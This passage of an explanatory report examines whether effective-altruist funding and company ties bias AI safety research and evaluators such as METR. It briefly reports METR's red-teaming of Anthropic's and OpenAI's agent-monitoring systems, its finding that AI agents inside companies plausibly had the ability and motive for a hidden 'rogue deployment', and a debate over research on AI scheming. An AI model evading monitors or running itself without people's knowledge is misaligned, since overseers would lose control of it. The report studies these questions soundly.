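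Those companies might face the rules that the article discussed, and a demand for strong evidence could delay those rules, so any bias from the ties would favor the article's argument. In October 2024 the authors added a note that several of them had unlisted affiliations and were giving only their personal views. They did not specify which authors or which companies, so a policymaker who wanted to take the ties into account would still have had to look them up.

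Casper and colleagues did not allege that the other twelve authors had hidden anything. They also answered the article's argument directly, writing that waiting for strong evidence can be self-defeating because governments may need transparency rules to get that evidence. This reply would be just as good if none of the seventeen authors had ever worked for a company.

Their argument was weaker when they asked readers to guess the sources of three quotations calling for more evidence before acting. The quotations came from members of Congress writing about AI in 2024, a doctor testifying about tobacco in 1965, and a scientist arguing against climate action in 1990. They sound alike, but people also ask for more evidence when the evidence is thin, and the comparison doesn't show whether that was true of AI in 2024.

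## Has effective altruist money skewed the findings of AI safety research?

Nobody has measured a funding effect for effective altruist donors the way Cochrane did for drug companies. The evidence is more scattered and includes complaints from people in the field, a close reading of one group of papers, and several studies whose results a donor alarmed about AI is unlikely to have hoped for.

If donors who fear AI have pushed research toward alarm, some of these things should be true:

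- Researchers with EA money estimate higher risks than other people who consider the same question.
- Studies that find no danger stay unpublished, or nobody mentions them.
- Grantees avoid questions whose answers might annoy their donors.
- Papers cite one another for claims that none of them has tested.

None of these would be conclusive by itself, because people who think a danger is serious are more likely to study it, whoever pays them.

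### Risk estimates

Open Philanthropy helped pay for the best-known comparison of risk estimates. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, brought together 80 specialists and 89 superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting contests. Over several months they estimated the chances of various catastrophes, argued with each other and revised their numbers. Karger and colleagues reported the results in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023). The median AI specialist gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent, a gap that the months of argument had hardly narrowed.

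So the donor funded research that produced a number sceptics could quote. But the gap between the specialists and the superforecasters is also consistent with bias. About 42 percent of the specialists said they had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. The movement may have made the specialists more worried, or people who were already worried may have joined it. The specialists may also have been more worried because they knew more about AI.

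In 2025 the institute checked the predictions that had come due and found that neither group had been more accurate overall. Both had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The superforecasters had given AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists 8.6 percent. Models from two companies reached that standard in July 2025. The superforecasters' estimate of extinction risk could still be the better one, but it is an unreliable baseline for measuring how much the specialists exaggerate.

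Researchers without EA grants also worry this much about AI. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, most of whom did not work on safety. In one version of the question, the median answer was a 5 percent chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly severe and permanent. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, has also taken EA money, and people who worry about AI may have been more willing to respond. Even so, it would be hard to attribute the opinions of so many researchers to grants they never received.

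### Results that did not suit the donor

In 2024 RAND, one of the institutions that Politico singled out for its Open Philanthropy money, published a study that gave little support to fears about chatbots and biological weapons. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) asked teams of researchers to plan an attack on paper. They randomly assigned some teams to use a chatbot as well as the internet, and the rest to use the internet alone. Experts scored the plans from 1 to 9. The eight main teams with a chatbot averaged 0.22 points less than the four without one, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.64). None of the plans scored as satisfactory.

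It isn't clear who paid for the study by Mouton and colleagues. Their report credits "gifts from RAND supporters and income from operations" and names no donor. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* records a $5.5 million gift from Open Philanthropy in April 2023, part of which went to a new research fund. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records another $10.5 million that October. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, could spend both gifts as he chose. Mouton and colleagues thank him for stressing the importance of research on AI and biological risks. Open Philanthropy also recommended $14 million for RAND's biosecurity work. None of the grant descriptions mentions the study.

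The experiment was small, and judging by the published statistics, the true effect of having a chatbot could have been anything from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 0.8. Mouton and colleagues acknowledged that who was on a team probably mattered much more than whether it had a chatbot. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned readers not to treat the findings as conclusive.

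The result was also less awkward for the donor than it might seem. Mouton and colleagues said it would be prudent to keep monitoring new models and that future tests should be larger, which a donor who pays for research on AI risk could easily accept.

*RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs* (large language models, the systems behind chatbots), a post on the effective altruism movement's main forum, summarised the study. The writer thought it "important to boost this negative result" because they had probably passed on more alarming claims in the movement's monthly newsletter.

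Later studies have given mixed results. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete a series of laboratory tasks, with or without AI. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on computer-based biology problems.

| Study | What it measured | With AI | Without AI |
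|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | Average score of plans, out of 9 | 3.30 | 3.52 |
| Hong and colleagues | Novices who completed the core laboratory tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* | Accuracy on computer-based problems | Over 17% | About 5% |

AI made a large difference on computer tasks but no clear difference in the laboratory. So few people finished the laboratory tasks that Hong and colleagues could easily have missed a moderate effect. When they later pooled all the tasks, their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

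One of the laboratory trial's two senior authors works at METR, which exists because of worries about AI, yet this trial too had an unalarming main result. The team had registered its main outcome in advance, which makes a disappointing result harder to hide.

Another RAND publication, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), argues the opposite, that current models do add to the danger. Both could be right, since Mouton and colleagues tested older models, from the summer of 2023.

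METR's best-known unwelcome result comes from a 2025 trial by Becker and colleagues, in which 16 experienced programmers worked through 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well. For each task, the researchers decided at random whether the programmer could use AI. Programmers took 19 percent longer with AI. They had expected it to make them 24 percent faster, and afterwards they still thought it had made them 20 percent faster.

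This result counted against a common worry in AI safety, that AI would soon speed up its own development. METR is not one of Coefficient's grantees, so the trial is better evidence about researchers who share the movement's worries than about Coefficient's money.

METR ran a follow-up with newer tools and reported in February 2026 that it no longer found a slowdown. Programmers from the original trial took about 18 percent less time with AI, and new recruits about 4 percent less, though chance could explain either figure. METR suspected that both figures were too low, because some programmers were holding back tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

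### Papers that cite one another

The pseudonymous LessWrong user 1a3orn (2023) makes the most detailed case for bias in *Propaganda or Science*. 1a3orn looked up every source on biological risk cited in a policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI. The paper argued that some future models would be too dangerous to release for anyone to download and modify.

Several of the citations led back to a single experiment, in which students questioned chatbots. It had no comparison group that used only a search engine, so it couldn't show that chatbots made anything easier. A follow-up by some of the same researchers also had no comparison group. Other sources were statements by Anthropic, whose data outsiders could not see, or speculation that the author had described as speculation.

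Most of the organisations in this chain had received money from Open Philanthropy. By 1a3orn's count, it had given at least $5 million to the Centre for the Governance of AI and about $1.4 million to SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit where two of the student experiment's authors worked. 1a3orn saw two possible explanations. Open Philanthropy might have sincerely wanted to know whether the models were dangerous, in which case the missing comparison group was an oversight, or it might have wanted citations to support a policy it already favoured.

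People with ties to Open Philanthropy replied in the comments on *Propaganda or Science*, and several conceded a good deal. A SecureBio employee, who disclosed the funding, agreed that none of the papers showed that existing models increased the risk. One of the policy paper's authors accepted the criticism of the biological sources. The main objection was that 1a3orn had blurred the difference between present and future models. A footnote in the policy paper says that its authors do not claim existing models are too risky.

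The SecureBio employee also said that biosecurity researchers often have evidence they think is too dangerous to publish. That is plausible, but outsiders then have to rely entirely on the researchers' word, and this is when a funding tie matters most. 1a3orn answered that anyone who wants laws passed based on secret evidence must be above reproach in their reasoning and funding.

1a3orn was largely right that in 2023 a small group of organisations with a common donor was citing weak evidence as if it were stronger. Whether the donor caused this is much less certain. 1a3orn never checked whether researchers without EA money were writing better papers on the subject, so the review has no comparison group. The choice of policy paper is also questionable. 1a3orn treated it as typical partly because four AI policy experts had praised it, but a commenter pointed out that all four were among its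 authors.

Two other facts count against the idea that Open Philanthropy was paying for citations. RAND, which had received millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy, published an experiment with the missing comparison group within months. Open Philanthropy had also funded the Future of Humanity Institute, where a researcher had argued in a paper that knowledge is not the main obstacle to making a biological weapon. 1a3orn could find no mention of that paper on LessWrong, the Effective Altruism Forum or the institute's own website. If that is right, the community overlooked a reassuring argument from an institute the donor had supported.

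### Two communities

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, looked at coauthorship in 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used keywords and a language model to find papers on AI safety or AI ethics, the field that studies present harms such as biased or unaccountable systems. Among authors with at least two papers, 83 percent of collaborations were within one field.

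AI safety and AI ethics seem to be separate fields. Only 16.9 percent of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author were connected by five or fewer coauthorship links, compared with 21.5 percent when the labels in the same network were shuffled at random.

Some of the more dramatic figures are weaker evidence of a divide between the fields than they appear. Roytburg and Miller stress that few people connect the fields, because the best-connected 5 percent of authors lie on 88 percent of the shortest paths between them. But the figure was 86 percent with shuffled labels, so nearly all of that concentration comes from prolific authors, who connect any network of this kind. About half of the authors in the study had also used terms from both fields in their papers, which is hard to reconcile with a complete separation.

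Specialists usually write with others in their own specialty, so an 83 percent figure for heart and kidney doctors would not be surprising. The separation becomes a problem if the two groups also fail to read and correct each other's work, which coauthorship data can't show. Roytburg and Miller did not count citations or record funding sources, and they left out preprints, where much of the work that critics complain about appears.

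In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) examined the AI safety community's web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They concluded that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk had merged into a single community that fuses moral convictions with claims to knowledge. A student can read the community's books, take its career advice, get a job through it and then judge new research by what people say on its forums.

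That describes how a shared bias could survive, and it is close to Goldman's worry about a field whose experts all have the same leanings. But it would also fit a community that happened to be right. Climate scientists, for example, also train one another, share convictions and feel strongly that the public should listen.

### Fear of losing grants

The best-known account of self-censorship comes from Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who did publish their criticism. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), they argued that existing methods for studying existential risk were not yet fit for purpose and might even increase harm. Cremer then described how hard the paper had been to write. The published version was the 28th, and more than 20 people had reviewed it. She said that senior scholars had warned them in private that criticising effective altruism's central figures would make it impossible to get money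 from EA sources such as Open Philanthropy. She also said that some had tried to stop publication, and that she and Kemp had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over the paper.

She also said that many effective altruists had judged the paper on its arguments and helped improve it. William MacAskill, whose ideas it criticised, replied that he was sorry and would be glad to fund more criticism like it. Others thanked the authors privately and asked not to be named.

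Cremer and Kemp did not know whether the fears about funding were justified, and Cremer did not describe a grant that anyone had lost. But a researcher who expects punishment will keep quiet even if the fear is unfounded. When one donor supplies most of a field's philanthropic money, a researcher who wrongly assumes that criticism is safe could lose access to most of it. Politico's anonymous sources in 2023 had the same fear, which suggests that it was not limited to Cremer and Kemp.

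These people were mostly afraid to publish criticism of the movement, its leaders and its priorities. Nobody in either account described changing a measurement or dropping an experiment. The accounts are good evidence that EA money has made some people reluctant to criticise EA, but much weaker evidence that it has distorted a result about what an AI model can do.

Some people have criticised the field despite having a lot to lose. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* criticises the field's tight circle of donors, friends and colleagues, although Coefficient is Transformer's own main funder. It quotes Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, calling the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, "misguided". He partly blamed grantmakers associated with Anthropic's leaders. His centre had received at least $4 million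 from Open Philanthropy. A well-known director can take this risk more easily than a doctoral student can, so such examples are weak evidence of how freely junior researchers can speak.

In the replies to 1a3orn, someone who had worked for 18 months at a research organisation with Open Philanthropy funding said that the funder had never asked it to study anything specific, except for one project of Holden Karnofsky's. This is useful testimony against direct control, but grantees can stay silent without being told to. The testimony also can't rule out that people choose topics they expect a donor to like, or that the donor chose the organisation because it already liked the organisation's topics.

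A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that the company's policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for unflattering implications, and that this affected which projects people were willing to start. No similar account has emerged of an EA donor reviewing a grantee's drafts.

Donors clearly influence which questions get studied, since that is the purpose of most grants. The rush into mechanistic interpretability is a plausible example. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, who study language models, wrote in 2024 that students needed advisers and funders needed people to fund. But donor money may not be the only reason interest grew, because the companies that employ many of the researchers were also keen on the topic.

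### Working outside peer review

Much AI safety research appears as preprints or forum posts that no journal or conference has reviewed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years in other fields. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish in the usual places. They tended to say that everyone they wanted to reach already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write such papers, or that they were too busy.

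Researchers who write only for colleagues can miss what outsiders already know. Specialists in language processing complained to Transformer that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability kept rediscovering existing methods. In 2025, Christopher Summerfield and colleagues raised a more serious problem. They compared research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes, when researchers who badly wanted apes to talk read too much into what the animals did. They noted that a small, overlapping set of authors from a tight-knit community had written most of the papers on scheming, and warned of bias and groupthink.

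Their criticism is useful because it does not depend on who wrote the research. It identifies the mistake the researchers might be making, treating a few striking anecdotes as evidence of intent, and readers can check any paper for it. This is also the kind of mistake we would expect from bias, since a researcher who fears scheming would tend to see too much of it.

Peer review would probably help less than critics hope. Machine-learning researchers in general now rely on preprints, so skipping review hardly distinguishes EA's grantees from their colleagues. Most of the drug trials in Cochrane's review had been published in journals, and reviewers had not removed the funding effect. A forum reader pointed out that the experiments in the biological papers had no comparison group. A researcher who co-wrote the follow-up paper agreed that, without a comparison group, it did not show that existing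 open models significantly increased the risk.

A revised version of that paper also drew a complaint from 1a3orn, who could find no experiment in it to support its new claim that one of its models had learned nothing from extra training on scientific papers. A journal editor might have insisted on such an experiment, but forum users can't make anyone correct a mistake properly, even if they find it quickly.

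### Why examples settle so little

Both sides have mostly argued from examples. Suppose independent studies report a danger half the time, and EA money affects findings as strongly as drug-company money does. At Cochrane's rate, about 64 of every 100 EA-funded studies would report the danger and 36 would not. Defenders of the field could then pick three examples from the 36, and critics could pick three from the 64.

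The reassuring studies refute the strongest version of the charge, 1a3orn's accusation that Open Philanthropy funded research that was "always going to give the same result". That was a fair description of experiments without a comparison group, but not of the work of RAND or the Forecasting Research Institute.

Donors may also fund people who already agree with them, as drug companies did in Holman and Bruner's account of industrial selection. This probably happens in AI safety too, since Open Philanthropy counted shared values in favour of its 2017 grant to OpenAI. Researchers' own beliefs, rather than their grants, could also bias their studies, as in the allegiance effect in psychotherapy research.

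Which of these has happened matters a great deal to anyone trying to fix the problem, though it may not matter to a reader deciding how far to trust the literature. Protecting grantees from donors' displeasure would do nothing about selection, but a wider choice of donors might help with both.

A proper test would start with a question that many teams have studied in similar ways, such as how often models deceive their users under given conditions. One group of researchers would identify who funded each study, including through general grants to the organisation behind it. Other people, who did not know the funders, would classify the conclusions, as Lesser and colleagues did for research on drinks. The studies would need to cover the same models or at least the same months, because a finding about AI can go out of date within a year, as METR's did.

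Researchers could look for suppressed results by comparing lists of grants with what the grantees eventually published. To tell whether the money influenced findings or went to people who already agreed with the donors, they could compare the same people's work before and after their first EA grant, or compare applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one. The second comparison would need the donors' help, since rejected applications are private.

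Circular citation would be easier to study. Gnewuch and Ruas have already measured the tendency of company-funded papers to cite each other, and someone could do the same for papers by Coefficient's grantees. The comparison group would have to be other papers on the same topics, because researchers who study scheming will cite each other whoever funds them.

No one appears to have published any of these comparisons for EA money, possibly because there are too few studies. To have a good chance of detecting a difference as large as that between 50 and 64 percent, a researcher would need nearly 200 studies in each group, and few questions in AI safety have even a tenth that many. Another possible reason is that papers often don't name their funders. For example, the funding statement in RAND's 2024 report, one of the best-known studies of AI and biological risk, doesn't identify the supporters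 whose gifts funded the work.

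## How independent are the groups that evaluate AI companies?

Third-party evaluators are outside groups that test AI companies' models or safety practices. Readers can rarely repeat their tests of unreleased models, so an evaluator's ties matter more than most researchers' ties do.

The best-known evaluator is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) recounts that METR began as a team inside Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center, which hired Beth Barnes, formerly of DeepMind and OpenAI, to run it. The team became a separate nonprofit in 2023, and Barnes is still its chief executive. METR is known for measuring the length of the tasks AI agents can finish on their own, based on how long a person would need to do them. On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies and named METR as a suitable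 choice. Kevin Bass published his accusation against METR two days later.

### Does Anthropic's money reach METR?

In a post on X, Kevin Bass (2026) argued that METR could not risk harming Anthropic because METR's funders depended on the value of Anthropic's shares. He wrote that METR was therefore "on Anthropic's payroll" and that Congress should investigate. His argument depends on several connected claims all being true.

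| Link in the chain | What the public evidence shows |
|---|---|
| Dustin Moskovitz invested in Anthropic | True |
| His shares are now in Good Ventures Foundation | Probable, but its tax filing doesn't name Anthropic |
| They are worth $7.7 billion and are most of the foundation's portfolio | $7.7 billion is the top of an estimated range, and "most" was probably wrong in September |
| Good Ventures pays for most of Coefficient Giving's grants | True |
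| Coefficient's money supports METR | Coefficient says METR is not one of its grantees |

Protos collected several statements about the shares but did not try to verify Bass's report. Moskovitz said that the shares "are entirely in our foundation" and bring him no personal benefit. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient, said the shares did not go to Coefficient itself. The foundation's latest available filing names hundreds of public stocks but groups private companies into general categories, so it neither confirms nor contradicts Moskovitz's statement.

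Forbes estimated that the donated stake was at most 0.8 percent of Anthropic. At the May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, that would be worth $7.7 billion, the figure Bass gives. The filing shows total assets of $10.1 billion. If the foundation's other investments had kept their value, a $7.7 billion stake would have been about 44 percent of the portfolio. At the price of Anthropic's November listing, the same maximum stake would have been worth about $12 billion and could have exceeded half of the portfolio. Bass's claim about this link may therefore only have been premature.

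Coefficient does not appear to fund METR directly. When it recommended METR to other donors, Coefficient said that METR was not one of its grantees, and METR doesn't name Coefficient among the supporters it thanks on its website. That list would be weak evidence by itself because it ends with "many others" and gives no amounts. Some of Moskovitz's money could still have reached METR indirectly. METR thanks the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) for recommending it to donors, and Moskovitz became the second donor to SFF's main round in 2026. But the list doesn't show which year's grants METR received or whose money paid for them.

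Bass could have made a stronger case with other names on the same list. Jaan Tallinn, for years SFF's main donor, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Eric Schmidt, whose foundation Schmidt Sciences also supports METR, took part in it. METR therefore has indirect ties to Anthropic through donors who invested in the company, though the size of their gifts is not public and they may have sold some of their shares.

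Ties like these are much weaker than being employed by an AI company. METR's other supporters include the Packard Foundation, the Pew Charitable Trusts, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. None of this funding clearly depends on Anthropic's share price.

METR also employs Ajeya Cotra, who used to make AI safety grants at Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy. Her move is a reason to expect the two organisations to see AI risk in similar ways, but it doesn't give METR a financial interest in Anthropic's success.

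### METR's rules about money and jobs

According to METR's *Updates*, the group raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. An evaluator with that much money can more easily refuse to work with a company that sets bad terms. It can also more easily resist pressure from a donor, as long as no single donor gave most of the money.

METR has become stricter about whose money it takes. In an earlier fundraising post, METR said it was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies who were not senior decision-makers, as long as these donations made up less than half of its funding. METR now tells donors that it cannot accept gifts made "by or at the direction of" employees of frontier AI companies.

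The old 50 percent cap would have been much too loose for 2026. Anthropic's employees may have pledged about $23 billion to charity, so they could easily have become METR's largest source of money under that cap. Refusing their donations is better evidence of METR's intentions than a statement of principle would be, because METR is giving up one of the largest sources of money available to AI safety groups. Their money might still reach METR if an employee gives to a pooled fund without directing the donation and the fund then chooses METR.

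The companies still let METR use their models for free, which METR listed in its earlier post as one of its conflicting incentives. With $71 million in new commitments, METR could probably pay for much of its use of public models. But it can't buy access to unreleased models or to a company's staff and records, and no rule about donations would stop a company from withdrawing that access.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes a test in METR's conflict of interest policy for ties among its own staff. Staff should imagine publishing the full details of a conflict and of what the person with the conflict did. They should then ask whether a "reasonable person not affiliated with METR" would trust the assessment materially less.

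In November 2026, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. One of the evaluators had been in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR disclosed this in its notes on how it did the work.

That seems unlikely to pass the "reasonable person" test. In the survey by Barrios and colleagues, people's trust in a finding fell by 42 percent when they learned that its author was seeking a seat on a company's board. A job at a company about to list its shares might be worth more than many board seats. The effect on a team's report should be smaller than on a single author's paper, but a fairly small drop would be enough to count as "materially less trust."

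The disclosure let readers take the evaluator's job talks into account, but they still couldn't tell from it whether the evaluator had softened a question or dropped a line of inquiry. Removing the evaluator from the assessment would have prevented that doubt.

### What METR has published about Anthropic

If METR could not afford to harm Anthropic, its reports should be unusually kind to the company. Several are not:

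- In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities.
- In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument about the catastrophic risk of its models automating research and development. It found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. METR also published an updated review, and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public version of its report accordingly.
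- METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study of unreleased models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that AI agents inside such companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people's knowledge.
- On November 5, two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading, METR reported that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

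The May review is the most useful of these. After seeing Anthropic's argument for a conclusion that suited the company, METR said publicly that the argument was not good enough. An evaluator on Anthropic's payroll would have had little reason to do that.

The November report is harder to interpret, and a poor test of commercial bias, because it could have helped Anthropic in one way and hurt it in another. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the main estimate, which is that scores on a combined index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a margin of error from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself. The finding was awkward for Amodei, who had just asked the industry to slow down, but investors deciding whether to buy Anthropic's shares might have welcomed the news that its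 progress had nearly doubled in speed.

It is also a poor test of whether METR's own beliefs affect its findings. METR exists because its founders worry about AI, and evidence of rapid progress supports that worry. But its staff may not simply have found what they expected, since Zvi Mowshowitz remarks in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not foreseen a substantial acceleration. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors.) Ryan Greenblatt, now on METR's staff, had expected research to go only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast this year.

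We would learn more from comparing METR's reports on different companies than from any single report. If funding ties biased METR towards Anthropic, it should be harsher with Anthropic's rivals. In October 2026, a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's monitoring system, much as METR had attacked Anthropic's in March, and they too found new vulnerabilities. METR therefore criticised both companies, but two exercises are far too few to rule out a modest bias. A proper comparison would also require METR to report the number and seriousness of the flaws in the same way each time.

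None of this would persuade Bass, who argues that frightening findings serve Anthropic too, partly by bringing regulation that would suit it.

### The redacted report

Anthropic influenced the November assessment much more directly by deciding what the public could read than through its shares. METR had access to the company's internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed its staff. In its summary, which Mowshowitz quotes, METR warned that the redactions covered some of the key findings behind its conclusions about risk. The missing parts included the analysis of bottlenecks, the obstacles that might stop progress from speeding up further. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* adds that the redactions limited how METR could present its more detailed estimates.

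Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote "We redacted a lot" in a post reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the redacted details would have shown competitors how to go faster, worsening the danger that METR was worried about.

On November 27 Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. The company's head of UK and Ireland sent a reply a week later, titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). White declined to give the committee the full report or the missing information, again because it was commercially sensitive and could help other developers. White accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify, and called it a trade-off that the company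 was still assessing.

Anthropic's reasons for the redactions are plausible. A recipe for faster AI research would be valuable to its competitors, and evaluators are a target for thieves. METR had two security incidents in 2026, though it believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. But Anthropic could give the same reasons for redacting a passage that was merely embarrassing, and outsiders could not tell the difference. Someone with no stake in Anthropic, perhaps an official at the AI Security Institute, could read the redacted and unredacted versions in confidence and say publicly whether the redactions matched the stated reasons. Byrne's committee would then have more than Anthropic's and METR's word to rely on, without seeing the secrets.

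Redactions may also reduce trust in an evaluator more than an unpopular donor would. In the survey by Barrios and colleagues, letting a company review the results before release lowered trust more than any other factor.

### AEF-1 and its gaps

METR fills in a checklist about its independence for some of its assessments. The checklist comes from AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*), a standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations. Under AEF-1, the company that supplies a model must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and the evaluator must disclose conflicts of interest relevant to the work.

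Joe Bak-Coleman, who led the study of industry ties in social media research, published two essays about the forum in late 2026. In the first, he mapped its members' links to AI companies and effective altruist donors, and asked how readers would feel if oil companies and a charity called "Carboniferous Giving" had similar links to an environmental inspector. The question is an appeal to readers' dislike of oil companies, similar to the earlier comparison of technology companies with tobacco. But he was writing partly about whether the public would accept the evaluators as independent, so readers' reactions are relevant.

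People involved in the forum responded by pointing Bak-Coleman to the AEF-1 standard. In his second essay, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), he complains that the standard runs to about 19 pages without drawing on the large literature on conflicts of interest, and he alleges five gaps in it.

The most serious gap is that the checklist asks whether evaluation staff work for the company or its direct competitors "simultaneously", but not about a job that ended last month or may start next month. The evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic could therefore truthfully answer "No". Bak-Coleman also names Tom Cunningham, who left OpenAI for METR and then contributed to its report on four companies, including OpenAI. The report's AEF-1 checklist did not mention his previous job. Scientific journals normally ask authors about the past few years.

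AEF-1 also forbids control of an evaluator by the company it is evaluating, but not by that company's competitors. In April 2025 Anthropic invested in Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, and in November 2026 OpenAI chose Goodfire as an evaluator. If Anthropic still has its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would allow Goodfire to continue as an evaluator. There is no public evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire. If the stake did influence Goodfire, it would presumably make Goodfire more likely to find fault with OpenAI, whereas most people worry that evaluators will be too lenient.

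Bak-Coleman uses a story about two fictional siblings to illustrate several of the other gaps, which concern relatives and friends, future access, and donors' holdings. Andy gives his sister his shares in their AI company and leaves to found an evaluator, funded by a charity that their father, an investor in the company, set up. While Andy is evaluating his sister's models, she offers him a well-paid job. He worries that if his report is critical, he will lose both the job and any future invitation to evaluate the company. Bak-Coleman says that no specific question in the AEF-1 checklist would reveal any of this. Bass alleged that METR had a tie like the one to Andy's father, a donor with a stake in the company being evaluated.

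The best defence of AEF-1 is that its general rule is broader than its checklist. Under that rule, an honest Andy would have to disclose all of these conflicts because they are plainly relevant. METR disclosed the job talks in November, which is how Bak-Coleman knew about them. But the rule depends on evaluators recognising their own conflicts, and the checklist's specific questions are there to help those who don't. Adding "in the past three years, or in current discussions" to the question about employment would close the checklist's largest gap.

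Disclosure would help little with future access, because every evaluator hopes the company will invite it back. Only a change in who decides about access would make much difference.

### What other professions and funders do

No single rule deals with every kind of tie.

| Remedy | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing money from AI companies and their staff | Direct payment | Donors who own shares; free access to models |
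| Disclosing conflicts | Readers' ignorance of a tie | The tie |
| A waiting period before joining the company | The hope of a job there soon | Past jobs, friendships and shared beliefs |
| Keeping people with conflicts out of the final decision | Their votes | Their influence on colleagues |
| Publishing without a company veto | The company's power to bury a verdict | Its power to hide evidence and choose its evaluator |
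| A fund that all the companies pay into | Dependence on one company | The interests that the companies share |
| Government funding | Dependence on companies and donors | The government's own interests |

Financial auditors are less independent than METR in one respect, because the companies they audit pay them. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding huge debts. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 then banned auditors of public companies from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. It also required the partner in charge of an audit to be replaced after five years, and made members of an audit team wait a year before taking top financial jobs at the client.

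The American accounting profession's code also requires an auditor who begins discussing employment with a client to tell the audit firm and leave the audit until the talks are over. Under that rule, the evaluator in talks with Anthropic would have had to leave the November assessment.

METR did not originally present itself as an auditor. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes a statement that nobody should consider METR to have "audited" GPT-4 or Claude, because those early tests were informal pilots. It would have been unreasonable then to hold a small research group to an accountant's standards, but it is more reasonable now that AI companies present METR's reviews as a check on their conduct.

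A waiting period would make it harder for evaluators to hire, though. METR has said that it needs people who might otherwise work at the leading AI companies, and that the companies' rising pay makes them hard to recruit. Some would turn down METR if working there meant having to wait a year before moving to Anthropic or OpenAI. A rule that applied only to the people who write a company's assessment, and only to jobs at that company, would deter fewer candidates and still cover the November case.

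Medical guideline panels have a similar shortage of experts without ties, because the doctors who know a drug best have often worked with its maker. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology let such a doctor join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations that the tie affects. They count ties to competitors too, so a doctor paid by the maker of a rival drug can't vote either. The US Institute of Medicine's 2011 standards recommended that people with conflicts of interest be a minority of any panel and that the chair have no conflicts.

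Evaluators could copy this quite easily. Someone who recently left OpenAI knows where to look for problems in its systems, so METR would lose a lot by excluding them. Former employees could help plan the tests and explain the company's records, while colleagues without ties to OpenAI decided the report's conclusions. This would help less with beliefs or donors that a whole team shares, and it would not work for a tie that everybody at the evaluator has, such as a need for continued access.

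### Evaluators inside the companies

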